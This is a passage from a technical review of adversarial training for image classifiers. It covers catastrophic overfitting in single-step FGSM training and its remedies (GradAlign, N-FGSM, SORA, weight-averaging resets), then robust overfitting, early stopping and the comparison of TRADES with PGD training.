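With α = 1.25ε, the terms under the second root are −0.326ε², 0.781ε² and 0.333ε², which add up to 0.789ε². The typical change per pixel value is therefore about 0.89ε, or 7/255. With α = 2ε, the typical change is exactly ε, so the random start no longer makes the perturbation smaller. Wong and colleagues also found that training collapsed with this step size.

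The ℓ2 length of a change matters because the straight-line approximation ignores curvature, and the resulting error grows roughly with the square of that length. Shortening a change by 11% cuts the error by about 21% if the curvature stays the same. This argument assumes a smooth loss, which networks with ReLU units don't have, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested it by experiment. They set part of each change to zero while keeping the largest change to any pixel value at 8/255, and found that the error still depended strongly on the ℓ2 length.

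If shortening the step is what helps, a shorter step should also work without randomness. With early stopping for every method, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 45.60% for random-start FGSM and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. But with a shorter step, the network never trains on the largest changes an attacker may make, and its robustness stays below that of PGD training.

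### How a single filter can cause the collapse

Catastrophic overfitting can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it with perturbations of up to 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. Around epoch 6, gradient alignment and accuracy under PGD fell together, as in the ResNet.

One of the four filters had turned into a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing neighbouring pixels and therefore amplifies noise. Its weights kept growing, unlike those of the other filters. When the researchers set this filter to zero after the collapse, gradient alignment returned from 0.08 to its pre-collapse level of 0.71.

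The Laplace filter changes the gradient by switching ReLU units on and off. A convolutional layer applies each filter to many patches of the image, and a patch contributes to the input gradient through a filter only if the filter's output on that patch is positive. On a clean image, the Laplace filter's output was mostly negative. A little random noise made it positive on nearly half the patches, so the gradients before and after the noise came from largely different parts of the image.

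For a network with one filter whose patches all count equally, the cosine is the number of patches active both before and after the noise, divided by the square root of the product of the number active before and the number active after. Suppose the filter is active on two of 100 patches before the noise and on 50 afterwards, including the original two. The cosine is then $2/\sqrt{2\times 50}=0.2$.

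No such cause was found in deep networks, so the small network shows how a gradient can become unreliable but doesn't explain how this happens in a ResNet.

### Limits by budget, and GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained classifiers without early stopping and tested them against 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaging the results over five seeds. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255. A random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. At larger budgets, free training and two-step PGD training could collapse too.

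| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90% | 0.00% | 43.16% | 18.50% |
| PGD-2 | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% | 42.08% | 24.04% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

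(On SVHN at 12/255, the free-trained networks gave the same answer for every image, which is right 18.5% of the time.)

Whether random-start FGSM training collapses depends on the dataset as well as the perturbation size. At 8/255, it works on CIFAR-10 but collapses on SVHN. On ImageNet at 6/255, the random start seemed to do harm. The network trained with it collapsed after three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. Each of these was a single run, so chance could explain the difference.

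GradAlign, the method that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the FGSM training loss:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big)$$

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. With suitable weights, training did not collapse at any budget up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10, or in runs of up to 200 epochs at 8/255. This is stronger evidence than the simultaneous drop in alignment and robustness, because it shows that keeping the gradients aligned prevents the collapse. GradAlign also did better under AutoAttack at 8/255, scoring 44.54% compared with 42.80% for random-start FGSM.

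The direction of the gradient seems to matter more than its length. At 16/255, GradAlign gave 28.88%, compared with 25.38% for CURE, an existing penalty on curvature, and an average of 13.64% for a penalty on gradient length, which varied widely between runs.

However, training with GradAlign takes about three times as long as FGSM training, because reducing the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient itself. Two-step PGD (PGD-2) takes only 1.5 times as much computation as FGSM and was slightly more robust than GradAlign at 8/255, so the penalty is mainly useful at perturbation budgets where PGD-2 collapses.

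GradAlign is also sensitive to its settings. Some of the original runs at 16/255 collapsed when λ was too small. When Zhao and colleagues tested GradAlign at that budget in 2026, all three of their runs collapsed, and even the best checkpoint reached only 17.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 20.56% in the 2020 paper.

### Longer perturbations and adaptive steps

Later fixes mostly change the attack's step size, change its starting point or add a penalty to the loss, according to the survey of methods in You and Lee's *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2025). One of the simplest is N-FGSM, introduced by de Jorge and colleagues in *Make Some Noise* (2022). It starts from stronger noise than random-start FGSM and, according to Teymourian and colleagues, skips the final clipping.

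Shortening the perturbation can postpone the collapse, but N-FGSM shows that it isn't required. In its usual setting for CIFAR-10, N-FGSM adds random noise between −2ε and 2ε to each pixel value and then takes a gradient step of ε. The mean square of the change is about $\tfrac{4}{3}\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^2$, so a typical change is 1.53ε. This is much larger than an FGSM change, and many of the training images lie outside the budget. Training at 8/255 still remains stable, with the same two passes per batch as FGSM.

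In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues took a collapsed network trained at 8/255 and measured its accuracy after moving each image different distances along the FGSM direction. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but much lower at 2/255. In the opposite direction, it was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting" and attribute it to a lack of variety in training, where the changes are large and fixed in size.

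Their method, SORA, varies the step size and adapts it to the curvature of the loss. Let $v$ be the slope of the loss at the end of the attack step divided by the slope at the start, both measured along the direction of the step. If the loss is quadratic, the slope falls at a constant rate and reaches zero at

$$\frac{\text{step}}{1-v}$$

In the earlier one-pixel example, where the loss peaks at δ = 4, a step of 2 reduces the slope from 1 to 0.5. The formula gives 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, which is the peak. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant of 0.02, about 5 levels, and uses a running average of $v$ from earlier batches. It caps the result at twice the budget and then, for each pixel value, draws a random step between zero and that maximum. The adjustment adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients.

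Comparing the directions of these two gradients also gives an early warning of collapse. In one FGSM run, their cosine similarity began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

SORA's main advantage appears on unfamiliar datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for SORA and 1.90% for N-FGSM. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the accuracies were 18.56% and 15.52%. The researchers found no settings for the older methods that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10, whereas SORA used the same settings on every dataset.

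Their own tests suggest that adapting the step matters far more than varying it. Removing the random choice of step for each pixel value lowered PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive maximum lowered it to 17.23%. This agrees with the 2020 experiment on corners, in which an accurate attack needed no variety.

### Features of the data and backdoor triggers

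Local curvature explains why FGSM fails on a collapsed network, but not why training produces such a network. One possible explanation comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting Can Be Induced with Discriminative Non-Robust Features* (2023), in which Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues concluded that easily learned features can lead a network to collapse. They added a simple pattern to each training image that depended only on the image's class. Such a pattern helps a network classify images but is not enough to make it robust. FGSM training then collapsed at much smaller perturbation budgets than on the original images.

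Zhao and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the attack itself. They compare catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, which an attacker plants by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network links it to a chosen class. A related technique adds patterns to all the images without changing their labels, and the network learns the patterns instead of the images. Zhao and colleagues argue that class information leaks into FGSM's changes and acts as a trigger, so the network classifies FGSM examples correctly without becoming robust.

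To test this, they kept a running average of the FGSM changes for each class and added a term to the loss that pushed new changes away from that average. With random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the added term raised accuracy under PGD-10 at the end of training from zero to 33.99%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.76%. Removing patterns shared within a class prevented the collapse, as the trigger explanation predicts, though the extra term might also have worked by changing the gradients in some other way.

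Another of their measurements fits the trigger explanation less well. A trigger should make the classes easy to tell apart, but the FGSM changes for different classes overlapped completely in a collapsed network, whereas they formed separate groups in a stable one. Zhao and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that the network has developed a separate pathway for attacked images. They also say that triggers make up only a small part of the changes for one of the two training methods they studied.

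They also found that collapsed networks contain some weights far from the average for their layer. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable at 16/255, with 36.21% accuracy under PGD-10 and 15.70% under AutoAttack. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch could also restore stable training, but the collapse tended to return.

### The collapse in detail

Most studies recorded accuracy once per epoch, which is too coarse to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary FGSM at 8/255 and saved its weights and a running average of them every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs.

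Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, the network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. With averaged weights, the network's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% over the same period. In a separate run with checkpoints every 25 batches, the drop took 75 batches.

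The cosine between the two attacks fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped, which gave some warning of the collapse. A test with only three PGD steps would have missed it, because accuracy under that attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack defeated the network.

The collapse didn't affect all images at once. Of the held-out images that the network initially classified correctly under attack, 16% became misclassified at least 100 batches before the median image. These tended to be images whose correct class had only a narrow lead over the next one before the collapse. Images became misclassified in a similar order in an independently trained network.

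Pan then measured the training loss on the path from the averaged weights $\bar w$ to the current weights $w$:

$$w(\alpha)=\bar w+\alpha\,(w-\bar w),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

The attack was recomputed at each point along the path. For the six pairs saved after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 lost 69% to 77% of its value along the path. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that this change hardly affects the training loss, so training neither pushes the weights toward collapse nor corrects it, and the weights drift.

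### Resetting to averaged weights

If the average stays robust while the weights collapse, training can go back to it. After each batch, the average $\bar w$ is updated as

$$\bar w \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w$$

so the weights from the most recent 75 batches make up less than 4% of it. After each epoch, Pan measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images. If it is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the averaged weights replace the current ones and training continues.

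The reset threshold can determine whether training recovers. Accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but fell by at least 9.6 in the first epoch of every observed collapse. In one comparison, two runs were identical up to epoch 18. The run with a threshold of 8 recovered and reached 50.61% under AutoAttack. The run with a threshold of 10 reset an epoch later, when the average had also deteriorated, and its final score was 7.94%.

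The reset can't fix plain FGSM training, where the average eventually collapses too. Pan therefore combines it with a stronger one-step method, which trains on clean images and penalises differences between the network's scores for the clean and attacked versions. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset collapsed and scored about 7.5%, while all four runs with it avoided collapse and averaged 50.45%.

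The evidence that the reset prevents collapse is still limited. Only one of those four runs triggered the reset, and four successes are statistically compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. In another run, accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the check would have missed the failure.

### Which explanations fit together

Explanations based on local linearity, gradient masking and epsilon overfitting all describe the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues identified in 2017, in which a curved loss leads FGSM to a harmless point. Shortcuts in the data and class-specific triggers are compatible with this solution, since they could explain why a network develops the curvature and how it then recognises FGSM examples.

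The main disagreement is over whether collapse lowers the training loss. Explanations based on shortcuts imply that it does, since a network that recognises FGSM examples can reduce its loss without becoming robust. The jump in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% supports these explanations. Pan's flat training loss is evidence against them, but there are reasons to doubt that it is conclusive.

Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads part of each label over the other classes. With ten classes, this keeps the loss above about 1.44 even for ideal predictions, while guessing gives 2.30. If the measured loss included smoothing, a 7.5% change could cover about a sixth of the range between those values. The path also starts from the averaged weights, which may already have a lower loss than the weights just before the collapse. Pan acknowledges that plain FGSM training has a persistent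 bias that eventually shifts the average too, which random drift would not produce. Drift may describe methods with extra penalties better than it describes plain FGSM.

Researchers also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. The four-filter network and the weight outliers found by Zhao and colleagues suggest that a small part of the network is responsible. When Pan restored the groups of weights that had changed most to their values before the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, below the original 40.9%. The damage was therefore widespread, at least in that ResNet. The two studies used different budgets and training methods, so both findings could hold for the networks tested.

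### How the best one-step methods compare with PGD

Pan compared the new method with results from Pan and Yao's benchmark, which allows no extra training data. The results are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
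| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Score penalties with reset | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

(NuAT penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images across a whole batch. LIET tries to remove label information from the attack. Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images, which usually predates the collapse.)

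The method with the reset matches PGD training with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and does slightly better on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. A CIFAR run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the fastest strong one-step methods. The reset never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so the gains there come entirely from the penalties.

The comparison with PGD is uneven because the PGD networks were trained without those penalties, and similar penalties might improve PGD training as well. Pan also chose the penalty strength separately for each dataset, and published the trial runs with their AutoAttack scores. If those scores guided the choice, the 0.25-point lead over PGD on CIFAR-100 could partly reflect tuning to the test images. The choice has a large effect, since the method scored only 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with the CIFAR-10 setting.

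Teymourian and colleagues argue that this kind of tuning undermines the purpose of fast training, because searching for good settings can use up the time that one-step attacks save. On datasets where good settings are already known, one-step training can now replace PGD at 8/255 with little or no loss of robustness. N-FGSM's failure on PathMNIST shows that a method that works on CIFAR-10 may fail on a new dataset, so models trained on new datasets still need to be tested with a strong multi-step attack.

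## Robust overfitting and early stopping, 2020

PGD training is prone to robust overfitting, which develops more slowly than the catastrophic overfitting that occurs in networks trained on weak attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter described it in 2020 in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. After a certain point in training, the network becomes less robust on new images while still improving on its training images. Early stopping, here meaning keeping the weights from the most robust epoch instead of the last one, avoids most of this drop in robustness. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 56.8%. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched TRADES, a 2019 method that had seemed to be a large improvement on it.

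### The learning curve on CIFAR-10

In ordinary training, test loss usually keeps falling along with training loss, so the common practice is to train for as long as possible. Rice and colleagues checked whether this also holds for adversarial training by repeating the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. They trained a 28-layer network, with layers ten times the usual width, on ten-step PGD examples for 200 epochs. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. During training, they measured accuracy under ten-step PGD on both training and test images.

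Robust accuracy on the test images jumped just after the first cut in the learning rate and peaked at 56.8%. It then declined, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs, or about 820 fewer of the 10,000 test images classified correctly under attack. Over the same period, accuracy on attacked training images kept rising, so the network was still learning to resist the attack on images it had seen, but this no longer helped it with new ones.

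Clean accuracy was 86.1% when robust accuracy peaked and 86.6% at the end of training, so anyone who watched only clean accuracy would have preferred the final weights.

### Best and final checkpoints

The same thing happened on four datasets and under both norms. In this table, "best" is the checkpoint (the weights saved after an epoch) with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, and "final" is the average over the last five epochs:

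| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust, best | Robust, final | Clean, best | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
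| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 59.9% | 36.8% |

(The clean accuracies under "best" belong to the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy. The networks were a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the wide network for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, and a ResNet-18 for the rest.)

In five of the eight settings, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. The largest of these rises was 1.4 points, on CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞, where robust accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

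The largest drops were on ImageNet, but they are harder to interpret. Rice and colleagues took two robust networks that other researchers had released and continued training them at a low learning rate. For the ℓ∞ network, this first raised robust accuracy from 33.6% to 37.3%, then lowered it sharply. Clean accuracy also fell, by 13.5 points. Results varied widely between epochs, with a standard deviation over the last five of 8.9 points for robust accuracy and 14.3 for clean accuracy. Some of the loss may therefore come from unstable training, which did not occur on CIFAR-10.

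The paper gives the ℓ2 budget for ImageNet as 76/255 in its tables, 128/255 in its main text and 3 in its appendix. The right value is almost certainly 3, though the published conference version still has both of the smaller values. The released network came from MadryLab's *robustness* software library, whose documentation lists a training budget of 3 for it. The documentation also reports that the network classifies 35.2% of images correctly under PGD at a budget of 3 and 54.4% at a budget of 0.5, which is about 128/255. The best result of Rice and colleagues, 37.0%, fits only the larger budget.

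### The effect of the perturbation budget

The table can't show how robust overfitting depends on the budget, because the datasets and networks differ too. A later study varied the budget alone. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs, and tested it under the same attack and budget. They repeated each run with three random seeds:

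| Budget | Best | Final | Points lost | Share of best accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 60.41% | 54.33% | 6.08 | 10% |
| 8/255 | 52.91% | 45.16% | 7.75 | 15% |
| 10/255 | 46.45% | 38.51% | 7.94 | 17% |
| 12/255 | 41.79% | 34.16% | 7.63 | 18% |

The loss in percentage points hardly changes at budgets above 8/255, but robust accuracy starts lower at larger budgets, so the fraction lost keeps growing.

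Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, varied the perturbation budget while training on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that robust overfitting vanished when the budget was small. *Soften to Defend* (2024) also reports that test accuracy rose overall under small perturbations, while large ones led to robust overfitting. This may be why accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell only 2.7 points with the ℓ2 budget of 128/255, although the network was also smaller. That attack is much weaker, and the best checkpoint classified 71.6% of images correctly.

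Liu and colleagues also repeated two of the 2020 experiments, with similar results. Robust accuracy fell from 55.64% to 48.81% for a wide network on CIFAR-10, and from 29.37% to 21.87% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Results differed between seeds by at most half a percentage point, so variation between runs does not explain the decline.

### How TRADES works

By 2020, several methods seemed to have improved on PGD training. The most prominent was TRADES, which won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Zhang and colleagues designed it by splitting the images that a classifier gets wrong under attack into two groups. The classifier gets the first group wrong even without an attack. It gets the second group right without an attack, but these images lie so close to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, that an allowed change can push them across. Robust accuracy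 is therefore clean accuracy minus the share of images in the second group. Their main CIFAR-10 network had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy, so at least 28.31% of the test images were in the second group.

The TRADES loss has a separate term for each group. As Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) write it in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, the loss for one image is

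$$L(\theta,x,y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for $x$. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

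It is zero when they are identical. The weight 1/λ sets how much robustness counts relative to clean accuracy.

Suppose there are two classes, and an attack lowers the probability of the correct one from 90% to 60%. PGD training uses only the loss on the attacked image, which is −log 0.6, or 0.51. TRADES adds the loss on the clean image, −log 0.9, or 0.11, to 1/λ times the divergence between the two predictions, which is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. With 1/λ = 6, the total is about 1.46, nearly all of it from the divergence term. That term would be zero if the network gave the correct class 40% both with and without the attack, because it only compares the two predictions and doesn't use the label. For the same reason, TRADES can also use unlabelled images.

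The attack in TRADES changes the image to maximise the divergence. It can't start at the original image, because the divergence there is at its minimum of zero and so its gradient is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a tiny amount of random noise before taking ten PGD steps.

"Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy" illustrates the need to balance clean and robust accuracy with points on a line whose class alternates every ε. A classifier that follows the alternation gets every clean point right but has zero robust accuracy, because an attacker who can move each point by ε can always reach the other class. A classifier that predicts the same class everywhere scores 50% with or without an attack. In this example, TRADES approaches the first classifier when 1/λ is very small and the second when it is very large. The trade-off is less extreme on CIFAR-10,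 where raising 1/λ from 1 to 5 in a ResNet-18 raised robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%.

### PGD training matches TRADES

Zhang and colleagues compared their TRADES network with the PGD-trained network of 2017. Under the same 20-step attack, the TRADES network scored 56.61% and the older network 47.04%. The gain of almost ten points appeared to come from the new loss.

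Rice and colleagues found that much of the robustness gain reported for TRADES came from when training stopped. The released TRADES code cuts the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends training at epoch 76. When they ran the method for the 100 epochs that the TRADES paper describes, the checkpoint just after the cut was the most robust, so the code had in effect been using early stopping. On their own 200-epoch schedule, the best TRADES checkpoint reached 55.9% robust accuracy, close to the published result, but accuracy fell to 49.4% by the end of training.

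Rice and colleagues found that PGD training matched TRADES when they kept its best checkpoint. That checkpoint scored 57.7% under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, about a point more than the published TRADES result. Under their own slightly stronger PGD attack, they measured 56.8% for PGD training and 55.0% for TRADES. They chose both checkpoints using the test images, so this choice favored neither method. They say that the two methods used the same network, but the TRADES paper describes a 34-layer network, and theirs had 28 layers. If both papers report the layers accurately, PGD training matched the published TRADES result with a smaller network.

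The results of Liu and colleagues on a ResNet-18 separate the effect of the method from the effect of the stopping point:

| Training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.91% | 45.16% |
| TRADES | 53.54% | 51.07% |

TRADES leads PGD training by 0.6 points when both use early stopping, but by 8.4 points when the best TRADES checkpoint is compared with the final PGD checkpoint. TRADES has an advantage here when training runs to the end, since it lost only 2.5 points to robust overfitting while PGD training lost 7.8. On the wide networks of Rice and colleagues, however, the two methods ended within a point of each other.

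A claimed improvement in adversarial training is therefore hard to interpret unless both the new method and the baseline use early stopping. Otherwise the new method gets credit for early stopping, which any method can use. Rice and colleagues also concluded that early stopping could match virtually all of the recent gains over PGD training. The evidence is strongest for TRADES, the only one of these newer methods that they retrained. They also measured robustness with PGD attacks, and because the scores are so close, a stronger attack such as AutoAttack could change the ranking.

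### Choosing a checkpoint

The scores for the best checkpoints in these comparisons are slightly too high, because the researchers used the test images to choose those checkpoints. A network's score varies a little from epoch to epoch by chance, so picking the highest of 200 scores favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. The choice also relies on correct labels, which nobody has for future images in practice.

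The solution is to choose on images that play no part in either training or the final test. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this purpose. The procedure is:

```
set aside 1,000 training images
best ← 0
for each epoch:
    train on the remaining images with PGD
    a ← accuracy on the 1,000 held-out images under PGD
    if a > best:
        best ← a
        save the current weights
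use the saved weights, and test them once on the test images
```

With a ResNet-18, the checkpoint chosen using held-out images scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test images. The held-out loss also followed the test loss closely throughout training.

Robust accuracy measured on 1,000 held-out images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is precise enough to detect robust overfitting on CIFAR-10, which lowers robust accuracy by about eight points, but not to reliably separate two nearly equal checkpoints. Testing the 1,000 images with the training attack adds only about 2% to the computation for an epoch on the other 49,000.

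On CIFAR-10 the best checkpoint comes just after the first cut in the learning rate, so an early-stopping rule that ended training when accuracy levelled off might stop before the cut and miss that checkpoint. Once held-out accuracy has been falling for several epochs after the cut, there is little to gain from continuing. Stopping then saves almost half of the computation in the 200-epoch schedule.

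A different method with a similar name shortens the attack instead of the training run. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) stop PGD on an image when the network misclassifies it or soon after, which keeps the training examples from becoming too hard.

Dong and colleagues point out that robust and clean accuracy often peak at different epochs, so choosing weights by robust accuracy can also lower clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 run under ℓ∞, the final weights were half a percentage point more accurate on clean images than the chosen ones.

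A more serious risk is that the attack used for choosing may be too weak. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with TRADES and used ten-step PGD on held-out images to choose the checkpoints. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave these results:

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

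The unstable run scores more than four points higher under PGD but is only about half as robust under AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered its accuracy far more than PGD did, a sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues trace the problem to the second term of the TRADES loss, which rewards the network for making similar predictions before and after an attack. The network can achieve this by making its gradients useless to the attacker.

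Stability depends heavily on the training settings. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, all ten runs were unstable at 1/λ = 1, seven of ten at 1/λ = 3, and none at 1/λ = 6. A trainer can check the chosen checkpoint by running Square Attack on it. If Square Attack leaves far fewer images correctly classified than PGD does, the PGD scores used to choose that checkpoint are unreliable.

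### Learning-rate schedules

Since robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaks right after a cut in the learning rate, the sudden cut might cause the overfitting. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with four schedules that lower the rate more smoothly. One lowered it by 0.01 every 50 epochs over 500 epochs. Another held it at 0.1 for 100 epochs and then reduced it linearly to 0.01 over the next 50. A third followed a cosine curve from 0.1 to zero. The last was a cyclic schedule with a peak of 0.2, similar to the one Wong and colleagues had used for fast training.

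Robust overfitting appeared under all four learning rate schedules. The smoother schedules produced smoother curves, but their best checkpoints were less robust than the best one from the schedule with sudden cuts. A sharp drop in the learning rate thus seems to help the network reach high peak robustness, even though it soon declines.

They then varied the sudden cut itself:

| Schedule | Best robust accuracy |
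|---|---|
| Standard: from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 | 53.3% |
| Cut at epoch 60 | 52.6% |
| Start at 0.5 | 49.0% |
| Cut to 0.05 | 50.7% |
| Cut to 0.006 | 54.0% |

The timing of the learning rate cut matters little, and a somewhat larger cut helps slightly. These gains are small compared with the robust accuracy lost by training too long, and robust overfitting followed the cut in every case.

Robust overfitting doesn't require a cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, where the learning rate started at 0.01, robust accuracy began to fall before the first cut. Under the ℓ2 budget, it was already falling after the ninth epoch. Rice and colleagues suggest that the learning rate was already low enough for overfitting to set in.

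Short cyclic schedules can avoid overfitting because they end before it develops. When Rice and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM for 50 epochs on a cyclic schedule, the final network scored 46.8%, about the same as the 46.3% for the best checkpoint from 200 epochs with sudden cuts in the learning rate. With fewer epochs the network had not learned enough, and with more it began to overfit, so choosing the number of epochs served the same purpose as early stopping. This probably helped the short runs of Wong and colleagues too.

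*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes training wide networks with a 100-epoch cyclic schedule against image changes, such as fog and blur, that a model had learned from examples. The researchers used held-out images to choose a checkpoint after training, but they saw little overfitting and chose the final weights every time. The check is still worth running because the right number of epochs is not known in advance.

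### Wider networks and longer training

Robust overfitting seems to conflict with double descent, a pattern that researchers had found in ordinary training. As networks become larger, their test error falls, rises, and then falls again once they are more than large enough to fit the training data. Longer training also lets a network fit its training data more closely, so one might expect it to lower test error eventually.

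Rice and colleagues tested the effect of size by training 28-layer networks of different widths with PGD on CIFAR-10. The final networks showed double descent. Their robust accuracy rose with width, dipped, and then rose again from about five times the usual width, although networks of that width still could not classify all of the attacked training images correctly. The best checkpoints also improved with width:

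| Width | Best | Final | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| 20 times | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 |

Doubling the width made the network more robust but removed little of the overfitting. The narrower network with early stopping was 5.6 points more robust than the wider one without it. At every width, the final network did better than the best checkpoint on attacked training images but worse on attacked test images. Rice and colleagues concluded that network size and training time have different effects, and that robust overfitting is separate from double descent.

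Dong and colleagues dispute the second conclusion. They trained for far longer, at a constant learning rate, and found that the robust test error of a network five times the usual width fell again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network only got worse after its robust accuracy peaked, and a small one improved throughout. They therefore see robust overfitting as the early part of a double descent over training time, with the second descent coming too late to appear in runs of 200 epochs. The finding matters more for theory than for practice, because reaching the second descent takes about five times as long as the full schedule and ten times as long as reaching the early peak.

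### Alternatives to early stopping

Early stopping is one of several standard remedies for overfitting, and Rice and colleagues tested whether others could replace it. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tried several strengths of each remedy:

- Weight penalties add a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights (ℓ1) or of their squares (ℓ2) to the loss.
- Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image. A square of 14 by 14 pixels worked best.
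- Mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.
- Semi-supervised training adds 500,000 unlabelled images, to which an ordinary classifier has assigned labels. These make up half of each batch.

The results below use the best setting for each:

| Remedy | Best | Final | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% | 81.8% |
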